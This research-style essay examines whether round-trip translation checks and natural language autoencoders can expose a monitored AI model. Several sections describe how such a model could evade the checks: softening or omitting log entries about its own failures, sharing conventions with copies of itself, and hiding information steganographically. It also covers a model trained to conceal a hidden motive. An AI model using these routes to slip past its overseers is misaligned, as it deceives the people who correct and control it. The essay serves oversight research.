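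People also used the help differently depending on its form. A verdict is quick to use and can reassure people about good translations, as the quality labels seem to have done for the physicians, but the reader has no independent way to tell when it is wrong. A comparison takes more work but gives the reader some evidence to weigh. This contrast comes mostly from small groups, with 18 people per aid in one study and 30 or 35 in the other, so its direction is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

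### What carries over to an overseer

The results apply most directly to an overseer who uses test sentences, or to a human delegate who reads the log's language, because both can read the texts they compare. They would probably catch a glaring change but miss some smaller ones, and a table of specific questions might help them. An overseer who reads only the English translation is much more like the museum visitors.

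Nobody in these experiments chose the errors to escape notice. In the physicians' experiment they were Google Translate's accidental mistakes, and in the neighbours' experiment they came from a general list of changes. A deceptive model would favour plausible errors. The return translator also had no incentive to influence the result. Oksanen adds that none of the earlier user studies used a return translator tuned on the documents it had to check, so their readers never encountered systematic repair like that in the farm-machinery experiment.

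The closest evidence about help from a misleading source comes from outside translation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 1,192 people to rate news headlines or trivia statements as true or false. They then showed participants an AI system's verdict and let them revise their ratings. About half of the verdicts were deceptive, and some participants also received a reason for each verdict. Deceptive verdicts with reasons changed people's beliefs more than deceptive verdicts alone, and more than honest verdicts with reasons. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people. Reasons that did not logically support the verdict were less convincing.

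The researchers had selected the clearest explanations that GPT-3, a much older model, could produce, and they did not tell participants about the deception until afterwards. An overseer who already distrusts a model might be more careful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews similar experiments and finds that wrong explanations increased trust in some and reduced it in others. In one experiment, misleading explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially if they were not experts, and an overseer who cannot read the log is in the same position as those non-experts.

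Taken together, these findings suggest that a fluent, matching back-translation from an interested party could raise an overseer's confidence without adding evidence. This is an inference, since no experiment here tested it. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model softened an entry. An independent return translator might produce a match for 90% of faithful renderings and 10% of softened ones. After a match, the chance of softening would fall to about 3%:

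(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.03.

If the monitored model does the return translation and can produce a match 90% of the time whether or not it softened the entry, a match leaves the chance that the entry was softened at 20%.

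## The same model translating both ways: why a consistent distortion passes

A model that makes both translations can produce a perfect match without being honest, as long as its return translation undoes whatever its outward translation changed. With a tolerance of zero, the round-trip check accepts a rendering when

*B*(*T*(*x*)) = *x*.

The check uses the rendering, *T*(*x*), only as the input to *B*, and does not test what it means to an English reader. It therefore tests whether the original is recoverable, meaning that the return translator can reconstruct it from the rendering. The overseer wants to know whether the rendering is faithful, but the original can easily be recoverable from an unfaithful rendering, or unrecoverable from a faithful one.

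For example, the prompt that Burkert and colleagues gave their AI judges includes the original sentence and the back-translation, but not the translation itself.

*Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of the safety systems around image generators, compares prompts with versions translated out and back. An automatic evaluator found the same content in 98.46% of the pairs and different content in only 0.065%. The audit concludes that the outward translation did not systematically alter the prompts, because an alteration would have appeared as a difference. An overseer would like to draw the same inference. It is reasonable if the return translator preserves any alteration, but it fails if the return translator reverses the alteration.

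### Counting the pairings

Suppose the log can contain only four messages, and English has exactly one sentence with the same meaning as each. The table shows three ways to pair the messages with the sentences.

| What the original means | Faithful pairing | Last two swapped | All four moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup succeeded | The backup succeeded | The backup succeeded | The backup failed |
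| The backup failed | The backup failed | The backup failed | I kept the old files |
| I kept the old files | I kept the old files | I deleted the old files | I deleted the old files |
| I deleted the old files | I deleted the old files | I kept the old files | The backup succeeded |

Four messages can be paired with four sentences in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. The return translator can restore every original by reversing the pairing, so the distance between the originals and the back-translations is zero in all 24 cases. Only one pairing is faithful, and in nine of the others every message gets the wrong sentence. With ten messages and ten sentences there would be 3,628,800 pairings, and still only one would be faithful.

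If the translator may also use one sentence for several messages, there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to translate the four messages. The check rules out the 232 that merge at least two messages, because they can't pass on all four, but it cannot tell the other 24 apart.

With an honest, literal return translator, only one of the 256 outward translations would match on all four messages, because that translator turns "I kept the old files" into the log's words for keeping the files, whatever the agent meant by the sentence. The check's power to detect distortion therefore comes from fixing the return translation independently of the outward one.

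The same holds for any number of messages. Let Π be any reversible reshuffling of the English sentences and Π⁻¹ the operation that undoes it. If the model applies Π after translating outward and Π⁻¹ before translating back, then

*B*(Π⁻¹(Π(*T*(*x*)))) = *B*(*T*(*x*)).

The back-translation is identical, so no choice of *d* or *e* can detect the reshuffling. *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings* (2017) raises this problem for systems that learn to translate between two unmatched collections of examples. It concludes that round-trip success alone cannot explain why such systems learn the right pairing.

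If the translator sticks to one pairing, a few known pairs can be enough to work out the rest. *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (2023) gives the example of pairing the letters a, b and c with the numbers 1, 2 and 3. If a is known to go with 1 and c with 3, b must go with 2. An overseer who knew the right English for three of the four messages could deduce the last in the same way. But real languages have far more than four sentences, and a dishonest translator could translate the known ones correctly and distort others.

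The 24 pairings are not equally likely. A model that has learned from human translations will nearly always translate "kept" with a word that means "kept", and an overseer may have good reasons to expect the faithful pairing. But those reasons must come from outside the check, because all 24 pairings would have passed it.

### A softening scale

A swap of "kept" and "deleted" is a blatant lie that an overseer might discover by looking at the disk. Softening is harder to contradict, and it can be just as reversible. Suppose the model weakens every statement by one step on the way out and strengthens it by one step on the way back:

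| Original | Rendering | Same model's back-translation | Literal translator's back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner must be told | The owner should be told | The owner must be told | The owner should be told |
| The disk should be replaced | The disk may be replaced | The disk should be replaced | The disk may be replaced |
| Staff may restart the server | Staff could restart the server | Staff may restart the server | Staff could restart the server |

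The translation the overseer received weakened every statement, but the same model's back-translation matches the original word for word, so it passes the check at any tolerance. When the literal translator does the back-translation instead, the result has three differences from the original.

The scale needs a term weaker than any in the log. If the log also contained "could", then "may" and "could" would both become "could", and there would be no way to tell from the English which one to restore. To keep them apart, the model would have to render the original "could" as something weaker, such as "might conceivably". Reshuffling the log's own words cannot weaken all of them, because moving one down the scale means moving another up. An overseer might also find it odd if nothing in the English were ever compulsory.

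A model that softened only the entries about its own failures would avoid this oddity, but "should" would then sometimes stand for "must" and sometimes for an ordinary "should". The return translator would have to work out which was meant from the rest of the entry.

An overseer who tests the model with their own English sentences may also get a clean result. The model translates the English "should" as "must" in the log's language, then translates that back as "should". But there is no stronger word than "must", so the model probably translates the English "must" as the log's "must" and then back as "should", a change the overseer can see. Test sentences should therefore include the strongest wording the overseer cares about.

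### Good round trips with almost no correct translation

Guerin, Steinert-Threlkeld and Chemla (2024), in *The Impact of Syntactic and Semantic Proximity on Machine Translation with Back-Translation*, produced an extreme case with invented languages. In one experiment, two languages shared a grammar but had entirely different vocabularies of 1,374 words each. A small network learned from 100,000 sentences in each language, none paired with its translation. It was trained to restore scrambled sentences and to recover the original sentence after a round trip. Afterwards, its round trips scored above 70 on BLEU, but its translations scored below 7 against the correct ones.

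The network's errors were very consistent. Guerin and colleagues measured how much its translation of each word varied in sentences where it got the grammar right. For nouns, the average was 0.05 bits, compared with 7.3 bits for choosing a noun at random. This means the network almost always translated a given noun the same way, while a random choice would be spread over about 160 nouns. That translation was wrong most of the time, so the network had found a consistent but unfaithful pairing for almost a whole vocabulary.

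Another experiment, close to the smallest possible case, divided the vocabulary into two equally common topics. Nothing in the unpaired text indicated which topic in one language matched which in the other. In two of four training runs, about 65% of words came out in the right topic, and in the other two only about 35% did.

Correct translations of some words did not guarantee the rest. When the two languages shared 30% of their words, the BLEU score rose only to 23, and 92% of the words the network ever translated correctly were among the shared ones. Adding 1,000 correctly paired sentences to the training helped most. Scores then ranged from 67 to 96, depending on how the two grammars differed. The language pair that reached 96 with both kinds of training scored only 31 with those 1,000 sentences alone.

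Today's language models have read a great many human translations, so this kind of wholesale failure is unlikely between, say, Polish and English. It is more plausible with a private notation, because there are no human translations of it to learn from. The problem also arises for systems that describe a network's internal state in English and then rebuild the state from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that successful rebuilding does not in itself require the English to mean anything relevant.

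*When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (Kim, Graça and Ney, 2020) isolates the cause in a small experiment. A network was meant to convert between two "languages", one consisting of single lower-case letters and the other of single capitals. Copying each letter unchanged would also give a perfect round trip. The network learned the conversion in all ten runs from one starting point, but in only two of ten from another. All 20 runs finished with zero error on the training objective, so the score could not be used to tell which runs had failed.

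Kim and colleagues also describe a German-to-English system that translated "Vier Karten" ("four maps") as "Eight things". It had learned that "vier" was a number but not which one, since numbers appear in similar contexts. The researchers found that training on round trips could not teach it the difference. "Must" and "should" also share similar contexts, so a model that had learned a language without paired examples could plausibly confuse them too.

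### Why omission is different

A softening scale preserves all the information in the original, but an omission destroys some. Suppose the log could contain either of these entries:

*x*₁: "I deleted the old files without asking."

*x*₂: "I deleted the old files."

If the agent renders both as "I deleted the old files", the return translator receives the same text in both cases, so its back-translation can match *x*₁ or *x*₂ but not both. However skilled or deceptive the translator is, it can't avoid this without information from another source.

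Three things can generally help tell the two cases apart: access to the original, a good guess from context, or an incidental difference in wording between renderings that a reader would take to mean the same thing.

Guessing can work surprisingly well. If a clause is present in a share *p* of such texts, a translator who always restores it will be right in a share *p* of cases, and one who never does will be right in 1 − *p*. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 maintenance reports say "The owner must be told", and that the agent leaves this out of every rendering. A return translator that always adds it will restore 900 originals perfectly. It will also add the sentence to 100 reports that never contained it. (Adding it at random to 90% of the reports would be less successful, with 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% correct.)

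So the check could report a 90% success rate for an agent that omitted the sentence every time. The 100 mismatches would also be misleading, because in each one the back-translation has an extra sentence, which looks like a mistake by the return translator rather than an omission by the agent. The tuned return translator that Oksanen tested did this sort of guessing with weakened obligations, although nobody had intended it to.

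Rare content gives the opposite pattern. Suppose that "without asking" belongs in only 10 of 1,000 entries, and the agent omits it from all ten. When translating back, the best guess is never to restore the phrase, which is right for 99% of entries. An overseer who looked only at the average would see little wrong. But the ten mismatches are the entries in which the agent acted without permission, so an overseer who followed up every mismatch would find them all.

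The more details a rendering omits, the less likely the return translator is to guess them all correctly. If a rendering leaves out five unrelated details, and the return translator can guess each with 90% accuracy, it will restore all five in only about 59% of cases (0.9⁵). A heavily abridged log should therefore fail the check often, as long as the return translator really is guessing.

### An image translator that passed by hiding detail

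The classic demonstration that training can provide the missing help comes from images. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) introduced CycleGAN, a system that learns to turn one kind of image into another, such as aerial photographs into maps, from two unmatched collections. One network turns photographs into maps, a second turns maps into photographs, and further networks check whether the results look real. Realism alone was not enough, because a network could turn a photograph into a realistic but unrelated map. The designers therefore also required that a photograph turned into a map and back look almost the same as the original.

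Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. (Steganography is hiding a message inside something innocuous.) They then gave it a new photograph showing a white roof patterned with black dots. The roof was plain grey in the resulting map, but the dots reappeared in the right places in the photograph that the second network made from that map. Something similar happened with nearly every photograph they tried.

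The photograph could be recovered from the generated map because the map only looked plain. When Chu and colleagues increased its contrast, they found faint variation in areas that had seemed empty. By the argument about omission, recovering the photograph from a plain map should be impossible, because a map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so many photographs share the same map.

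The researchers then damaged the map to find out where it held the information about the photograph. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, altered the reconstructed photograph nearly as much as far stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise that varied gradually across the image had little effect. Most of the information was therefore in fine detail that nobody would notice, not in the visible roads and buildings.

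Chu and colleagues could even make the second network produce a photograph of their choice from almost any map by changing the map imperceptibly. The required change shrank as training went on, so the second network was becoming more sensitive to this kind of signal while the first learned to supply it. Training adjusted both networks to reduce the difference between each photograph and its reconstruction, and a faint signal was an effective way to do that, although nobody had designed one.

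A later paper, *Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), includes an even clearer case of omission. It used CycleGAN to generate microscope images of cell nuclei from drawings that marked where the nuclei should be. In one severe case, the generated image showed a single nucleus, yet the return network rebuilt the full drawing from it almost perfectly. Leaving nuclei out hardly made the image less realistic, so the networks that scored realism did little to prevent it.

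Utz and colleagues responded by removing the finest detail from each image before the return step during training. The generated images still did not always match the original drawings, but the rebuilt drawings now matched the images, so comparing the rebuilt drawings with the originals could reveal what the images had left out. An overseer would want the same from a return translation.

Researchers who work on image translation have also recognized that a reversible translation can be wrong. Cherian and Sullivan (2018), in *Sem-GAN*, observe that being able to reverse a translation "does not necessarily enforce semantic correctness", and they add a separate requirement that each part of the image keep its identity. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (2020) describes translations that change what an image depicts while preserving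 the information needed to change it back.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language. A sentence has far less room for hidden detail than an image, and CycleGAN's two networks learned together on thousands of round trips, which most language models have not done. The result is therefore stronger evidence about what happens when developers reward successful round trips than about an ordinary model used as a translator.

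Some developers do reward successful round trips, however. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains translators this way, and one of its comparison methods trains a single model to translate English into another language and back so that the result matches the original. This can be useful for languages with few human translations, but it would be a bad idea when the round trip is an overseer's check. If a company noticed that its agent's logs failed the round trip and trained the agent until they passed, it would be rewarding logs from which the original can be recovered, and the logs could become less faithful as a result.

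### Interpreters at the Ottoman court

Human translators have produced something like the softening scale. In *From Babel to Dragoman* (1999), the historian Bernard Lewis compared letters that Ottoman sultans sent to Elizabeth I in the late sixteenth century with the Italian translations the English received. The sultan regarded other rulers as enemies or vassals. In a document allowing English merchants to trade in his lands, Murad III wrote that the queen had "declared her servitude and attachment", which the Italian version translated as "sincera amicizia" (sincere friendship). Lewis calls such changes "systematic, intentional mistranslation" by the dragomans, the interpreters who handled diplomacy in Istanbul.

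Lewis thinks it safe to assume that the dragomans did the reverse with the queen's replies, so that her friendship reached the sultan as humble submission. If so, a back-translation check would have missed the distortion. A suspicious official who had the same interpreters put the Italian letter back into Turkish would have read about servitude, as in the original, and would never have learned that the English had read about friendship. However, Lewis documents only the translations out of Turkish, and he does not describe anyone trying such a check.

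The dragomans also softened messages. According to Lewis, European ambassadors complained that their interpreters, who lived under Ottoman rule, were too frightened to deliver a harsh message and turned it into a humble request. An honest translator who put that request back into French or English would probably have exposed the change at once.

### Could separate copies agree on a convention?

One precaution is to give the return translation to a fresh copy of the model that has no memory of the outward one. To reverse the softening scale, the second copy would have to know that "should" stands for "must", which it couldn't infer from the ordinary meaning of "should". This precaution probably catches softenings that a model improvises for one entry. If one copy writes "tidied" for "deleted", another will most likely translate it as tidying.

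It is less convincing about habits, because copies of a model have the same training and could have picked up the same convention from it. Dragomans could also pick up conventions from their training. Rothman's *Interpreting Dragomans* compares two Italian translations of Murad III's 1594 letter to the ruler of Venice. One translator, Girolamo Alberti, had spent twelve years in the household of Venice's representative in Istanbul, and his wording probably followed conventions developed there over decades. The other, Giacomo de Nores, had grown up as a captive in an Ottoman household and learned diplomatic translation on the job.

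Where the sultan referred to privileges he had granted, Alberti kept the one-sided sense with "sworn Imperial Articles". De Nores wrote of an agreement between two parties, which made Venice sound more like an equal. Rothman attributes de Nores's wording to an imperfect grasp of Ottoman diplomacy, not to deceit, and cautions that comparing two translations cannot be conclusive. Still, two translators trained in the same household might well decode each other's stock phrases without ever having discussed them, while de Nores might have misread them.

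Shared interests can have a similar effect. In Levantine Heritage's *Bernard Lewis discusses the history of interpreters*, a radio interview, Lewis recalls comparing English translations of the same Arabic broadcasts. Translators who worked for the British government usually toned down or left out anything anti-British but kept anything anti-American, and those who worked for the American government did the opposite. This is one historian's memory from decades earlier, but if it is accurate, translators with the same employer slanted their work in the same direction, apparently without a secret agreement, and two copies of one model have much more in common than two colleagues do.

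There is also some direct evidence that translation models are best at translating their own output back. *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation* (2024) tested models that translate between Italian and a variety of Ladin, a minority language in northern Italy. The models scored about equally well on an ordinary test, but when 10,000 sentences were translated out and back, the results were worse if a different model did the return translation. However, all the models could translate one model's output back well.

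None of those models was trying to deceive anyone, and using sentences from their training data inflated the scores. So the study supports the idea that copies of a model share habits, but not that a copy would undo a softening when translating back. An overseer who has the choice should still prefer a different translator for the return step to a fresh copy of the first.

### Instructions and a hidden original

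Asking for a literal back-translation is a poor safeguard when the overseer suspects the model of softening its own log, since a model willing to mistranslate in the first translation has already disregarded one instruction to translate accurately. The request is more useful with a capable, honest model, which can be expected to keep the word "should" when it appears in the text to be translated back. In the Lost in Translation benchmark, the stronger models often reproduced awkward wording when told to be faithful.

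Hiding the original from the return translator is more useful. If the agent has left "without asking" out of ten entries, a return translator that can consult the log can restore the phrase in all ten, but one without access will probably leave it out. This precaution usually takes little effort and works best against the omission of unexpected facts. But if the agent can open files on the company's servers, hiding the log takes more than starting a new conversation.

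Hiding the original from the return translator does not stop the two copies of the model from using a convention they already share. With the softening scale, the return translator could restore each "must" from the "should" in the rendering, without seeing the log. Hiding the original also does not stop the return translator from correctly guessing routine content.

None of the studies described here put a deliberately dishonest language model through a round-trip check, although such an experiment may exist. A consistent distortion can provably pass the check, and omitted detail came back in CycleGAN, a real system. Neither result shows how often a language model would manage this in an agent's log. Researchers could measure that by planting softened renderings of entries whose meaning they know and comparing how many pass when the return translator is a copy of the same model, a different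 model, or a literal-minded human. If many more passed with the copy than with the human, the most likely explanation would be a convention that the copies share.

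## Originals that only the model can read: round trips through internal activations

Some people can read a log in a rare language, but nobody can read a model's internal state. A language model turns the text it receives into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute its next word. Each activation encodes some of what the model has computed at that point in the text.

An overseer may want to read a model's activations because the model does not write down everything it computes. For example, its activations might encode that it is being tested even though its output never mentions this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a system, developed at Anthropic, that describes activations in English and uses a round trip to judge the descriptions.

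### How a natural language autoencoder works

The system uses three copies of the same model.

1. The first copy is the monitored model itself, which does not change. It reads a text, and the researchers record its activation, *h*, at one word.
2. The second copy, the describer, receives *h* and writes a description, *z*, which is a few short paragraphs of English.
3. The third copy, the rebuilder, reads *z* without seeing *h* and produces a new list of numbers, *R*(*z*).
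4. A program measures the distance between *h* and *R*(*z*).

So the activation is the original, the description is the rendering, and the rebuilder does the return translation. Training adjusts the describer and the rebuilder together to reduce the average error,

*L* = E‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, and E is the average over many activations and descriptions. The rebuilder learns by comparing its output with the real activation. The describer learns by trial and error, as training makes it more likely to write the kind of description from which the rebuilder does well.

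Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 10 and the rebuilt activations had an error of 3, the fraction would be 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A perfect round trip scores 1. The systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The comparison is easier to trust with activations than with a log, because both versions of the original are lists of numbers. A short program can measure the distance between them, so the overseer doesn't need a delegate who can read the original. Whether a small distance means the English is accurate is a separate question.

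Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training goal does not require a description to be readable or related to what the activation contains. In some early runs, the describer began producing garbled text while the score went up. To prevent this, they first trained the describer and the rebuilder on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, they then penalised the describer for drifting from the style it had learned. The summaries and the penalty, rather than the round trip, therefore make the descriptions readable. Claude wrote the summaries without seeing the activations, by reading the text and imagining what a model would be thinking at that point.

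### Evidence that the descriptions carry meaning

In the best-known demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then edited the description to be about a mouse, replacing "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the couplet. The change worked about half the time, and some of the new endings were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

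A push made from text about a mouse might simply make a model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one, and Claude nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adjusted the activation to match, odd numbers became much more common. (The original behaviour was fragile. It depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.)

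Both experiments are better evidence about the rebuilder than about the describer. They show that the rebuilder can turn English into numbers that affect the model predictably. But the researchers could presumably have produced a similar effect with two sentences they wrote themselves, so the experiments do not prove that the describer's account of the activation was correct.

An audit with a known answer tested the describer more directly. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed a reward model (a program that grades a model's answers during training) would score highly, and to conceal this motive. As a result, it had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor without access to the training data had to find the motive behind them. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded in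 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read descriptions of the activations, and in less than 3% when it could not, even with other tools for studying a model's internals.

Most of the audits still failed, and the results depended on which activations were described. Descriptions of activations from a later stage of the model's processing mentioned individual habits but not the motive. But the auditor's success is good evidence that some descriptions contain real information, because the researchers had planted the motive and could tell when the auditor had found it.

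Descriptions also helped to explain a real fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language well before the model used it, and in one case before anything in the prompt suggested Russia. This led the researchers to look for, and find, faulty training examples that paired English translations of foreign questions with untranslated answers.

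Finally, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the rebuilt activation became. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one. This is the only one of these tests in which the round trip itself appears to favour true claims. However, the pattern was noisy, and the researchers call the rebuilder only a weak check on any one claim.

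Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the rebuilder was responding to how close a claim was to the text's topic, not to whether it was true. Deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. True claims would then matter most simply because they tend to be closest to the topic. Their second argument seems hard to answer. If false claims made the score worse, training should have reduced them, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout.

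### False details and how researchers work around them

The descriptions get many details wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text did not mention. In the rhyme experiment, a description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and even the false claims were usually related to the subject.

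Chalnev, who independently devised much the same method, found a similar pattern. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob produced a description in which Sarah gives away marbles. Even so, when a program had to pick the original of each rebuilt activation out of 1,000, it was right 95.7% of the time, which Chalnev says "mostly confirms that the cycle is working".

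Chalnev also found omissions. The describer read activations from a model that had just seen a sum with a two-digit answer, and in 50 attempts its descriptions never gave that answer. A simple program trained to read the first digit from such activations was right every time, so at least part of the answer was in the original but missing from the rendering.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deal with the errors by reading descriptions for their themes and putting little weight on any single detail. They trust a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words, because they found that recurring claims were true more often. They also check claims about the text against the text itself, and look for independent evidence before relying on a claim about the model's reasoning.

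This is sensible advice, but Šekrst and Geld object that it is hardest to follow where an overseer most needs it. An overseer can read a prompt to see whether it mentions a white jacket, but has no comparable way to check whether a model believed that it was taking a test. Anthropic reports that descriptions showed signs of such a belief on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users. The researchers tested this indirectly, for instance by rewriting test questions to look more realistic, and the signs generally became less frequent, as they had predicted. But the same pattern would appear if the model merely registered that prompts looked artificial and had no belief about tests.

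### Training that started from false descriptions

If the round trip kept descriptions accurate, it should correct a describer that starts out writing nonsense. In the summer of 2026, researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using Anthropic's released training code. They changed only the summaries that Claude wrote for the first stage of training.

Their mildest change was to end every summary with a joke, the Roman senator Cato's line "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". The describer learned to add it to every description, but the main training removed it from all of them in fewer than 100 steps out of about 780. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a sentence that is the same every time doesn't help the rebuilder tell one activation from another, so dropping it left room for words that did.

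They then had Claude weave a love of Carthage into the summaries to make it harder to remove. One summary, for example, compared the items in a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end, only 2 in 1,000 did, one of them about Carthage College, and neither showed any affection for Carthage.

In the main experiment, Claude was told to write summaries in which every statement was related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. Some of what it wrote was still true, and it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly.

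After training, a newer Claude model divided the descriptions of 1,000 unfamiliar texts into separate claims and judged each claim against its text, giving partial credit generously. The experimenters call a claim that is true of the text "plausible" rather than "true" because nobody knows exactly what an activation contains.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the first stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
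| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the first stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false start was a large handicap at first, but the main training removed nearly all of it. The describer reached 0.68, almost as high as the normal one, though 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. One text about exercise broke off mid-word, at "exer", and its description got "exer" right but said the text was about a book.

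The results for the normal start are also worrying, because the main training raised its score from 0.61 to 0.70 but cut the share of plausible claims by almost two thirds. For the Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Training on the round trip therefore does not always make descriptions less accurate, but it did not make them much more accurate in either case.

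The experimenters suggest two explanations for the high score. One is that a few true words account for most of it. *Some observations about NLA explanations* supports this with a test on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Descriptions of its activations usually had three paragraphs, the last of which dealt with the final word of the text. Removing the last paragraph made the rebuilt activation far worse than removing the other two together. A describer trained on summaries containing only the last paragraph scored 0.67.

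The other explanation is that the falsehoods followed a pattern. If Claude tended to invent one kind of falsehood for texts about crafts and another for texts about sport, the rebuilder could learn to infer the subject from the falsehood even though the description was unfaithful, much as with a softening scale. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment does not separate them.

A quick further trial started the describer on attempts to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. It also ended at 0.67, with descriptions that read like pastiche. For a passage from Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, the describer wrote antique-sounding prose about friendship that ended with the passage's own last words, "it will be better for". The experimenter had limited confidence in this trial. If the result holds up, three very different ways of writing about the same activations get nearly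 the same score.

These results all come from one small and rather old model, trained on a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had used. A larger describer can be much more accurate. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, as were 28% of those about names and other entities and 24% of those about details. Yet the Opus describer scored only 0.61, lower than either Qwen describer, so a better score doesn't guarantee a more accurate description when different models are compared. The 99.3% also came from a deliberately bad start that a developer would have no reason to choose, so the 7.6% is more relevant to ordinary use of a small model.

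### How much one false claim changes the score

An overseer worried about one sentence needs to know whether a false claim in it would make the round trip noticeably worse. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on a released describer for Qwen2.5-7B by changing specific claims one at a time. Of the 1,517 claims, only about 2% made a clear difference to the rebuilt activation when changed. Dingeto regards this as a lower limit, because the test misses some claims that do matter.

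*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) seems to contradict this. In its tests on Qwen3.6-27B, about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the descriptions had no support in the text, yet the rebuilder relied heavily on them. Swapping them for others of the same kind lowered explained variance by 0.219, compared with 0.072 for rewriting the general subject and style. In one case, "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond, WA" became "Austin", and the score fell sharply.

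The results probably differ because Dingeto altered one claim, while the other test replaced all the specifics in a description at once. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports measurements that fit this explanation. Changing one token turned the rebuilt activation by about 1.6 degrees, while the rebuilder already missed the real activation by about 22 degrees. Matching that ordinary error would take around 62 altered tokens. False details can therefore have a large combined effect even if hardly any of them has much effect individually.

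Denamganaï also tested whether the rebuilder could distinguish a correct description from a version with one false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". The rebuilder turned each text into an activation, and the test measured which was closer to the real activation. The correct description was closer in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of different conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with versions that differed by one claim. With just 35 conversations, that result is compatible with the 50% expected from guessing.

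Rewording a description without changing its claims increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average, while a single false claim increased it by only 0.06 degrees. chrF has the same flaw, scoring "The owner should be told" as closer to the original than an honest paraphrase.

One weakness of this test is that it assumes the describer's own version was true. If that version already contained a false claim, the test compared two false claims, and there was no reason to expect the rebuilder to favor either. The describer's errors may therefore explain some of the poor result. Either way, an overseer could not use a good score to decide which claims to believe.

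### Private codes between the describer and the rebuilder

The describer and the rebuilder train together, so they could develop a code that no other reader shares. Dingeto found this in small artificial settings where the true content of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the rebuilder came to depend on false wording. A second rebuilder, trained without that describer's output, was largely unaffected by such wording but still used true claims. The share of coded claims that affected the result was 53–89% with the original rebuilder and 8–23% with the second.

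Tests on full-sized systems have found little sign of a code in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly. Denamganaï had a separate model rewrite descriptions, and the rewriting typically did about 2% as much damage as substituting a description of another conversation.

These tests can detect a code that depends on particular words, but not one that depends on meaning. A softening scale would survive both, because a paraphrase might change "should be told" to "ought to be told", and a French translator would choose a similarly mild verb. The describer that started from false summaries may have used such a code, since a false claim about Portuguese fishing villages keeps its meaning in French. Dingeto's method is more promising here, because a rebuilder that never trained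 with the describer cannot have learned its conventions that way.

### How far this applies to a translated log

The false-start experiment is a much more realistic case of false text producing a good round trip than the invented languages in Guerin and colleagues' work. Its describer was a language model that had learned English from ordinary text, and the descriptions looked like English sentences about real subjects. Nearly all of them were wrong, but the score barely reflected this.

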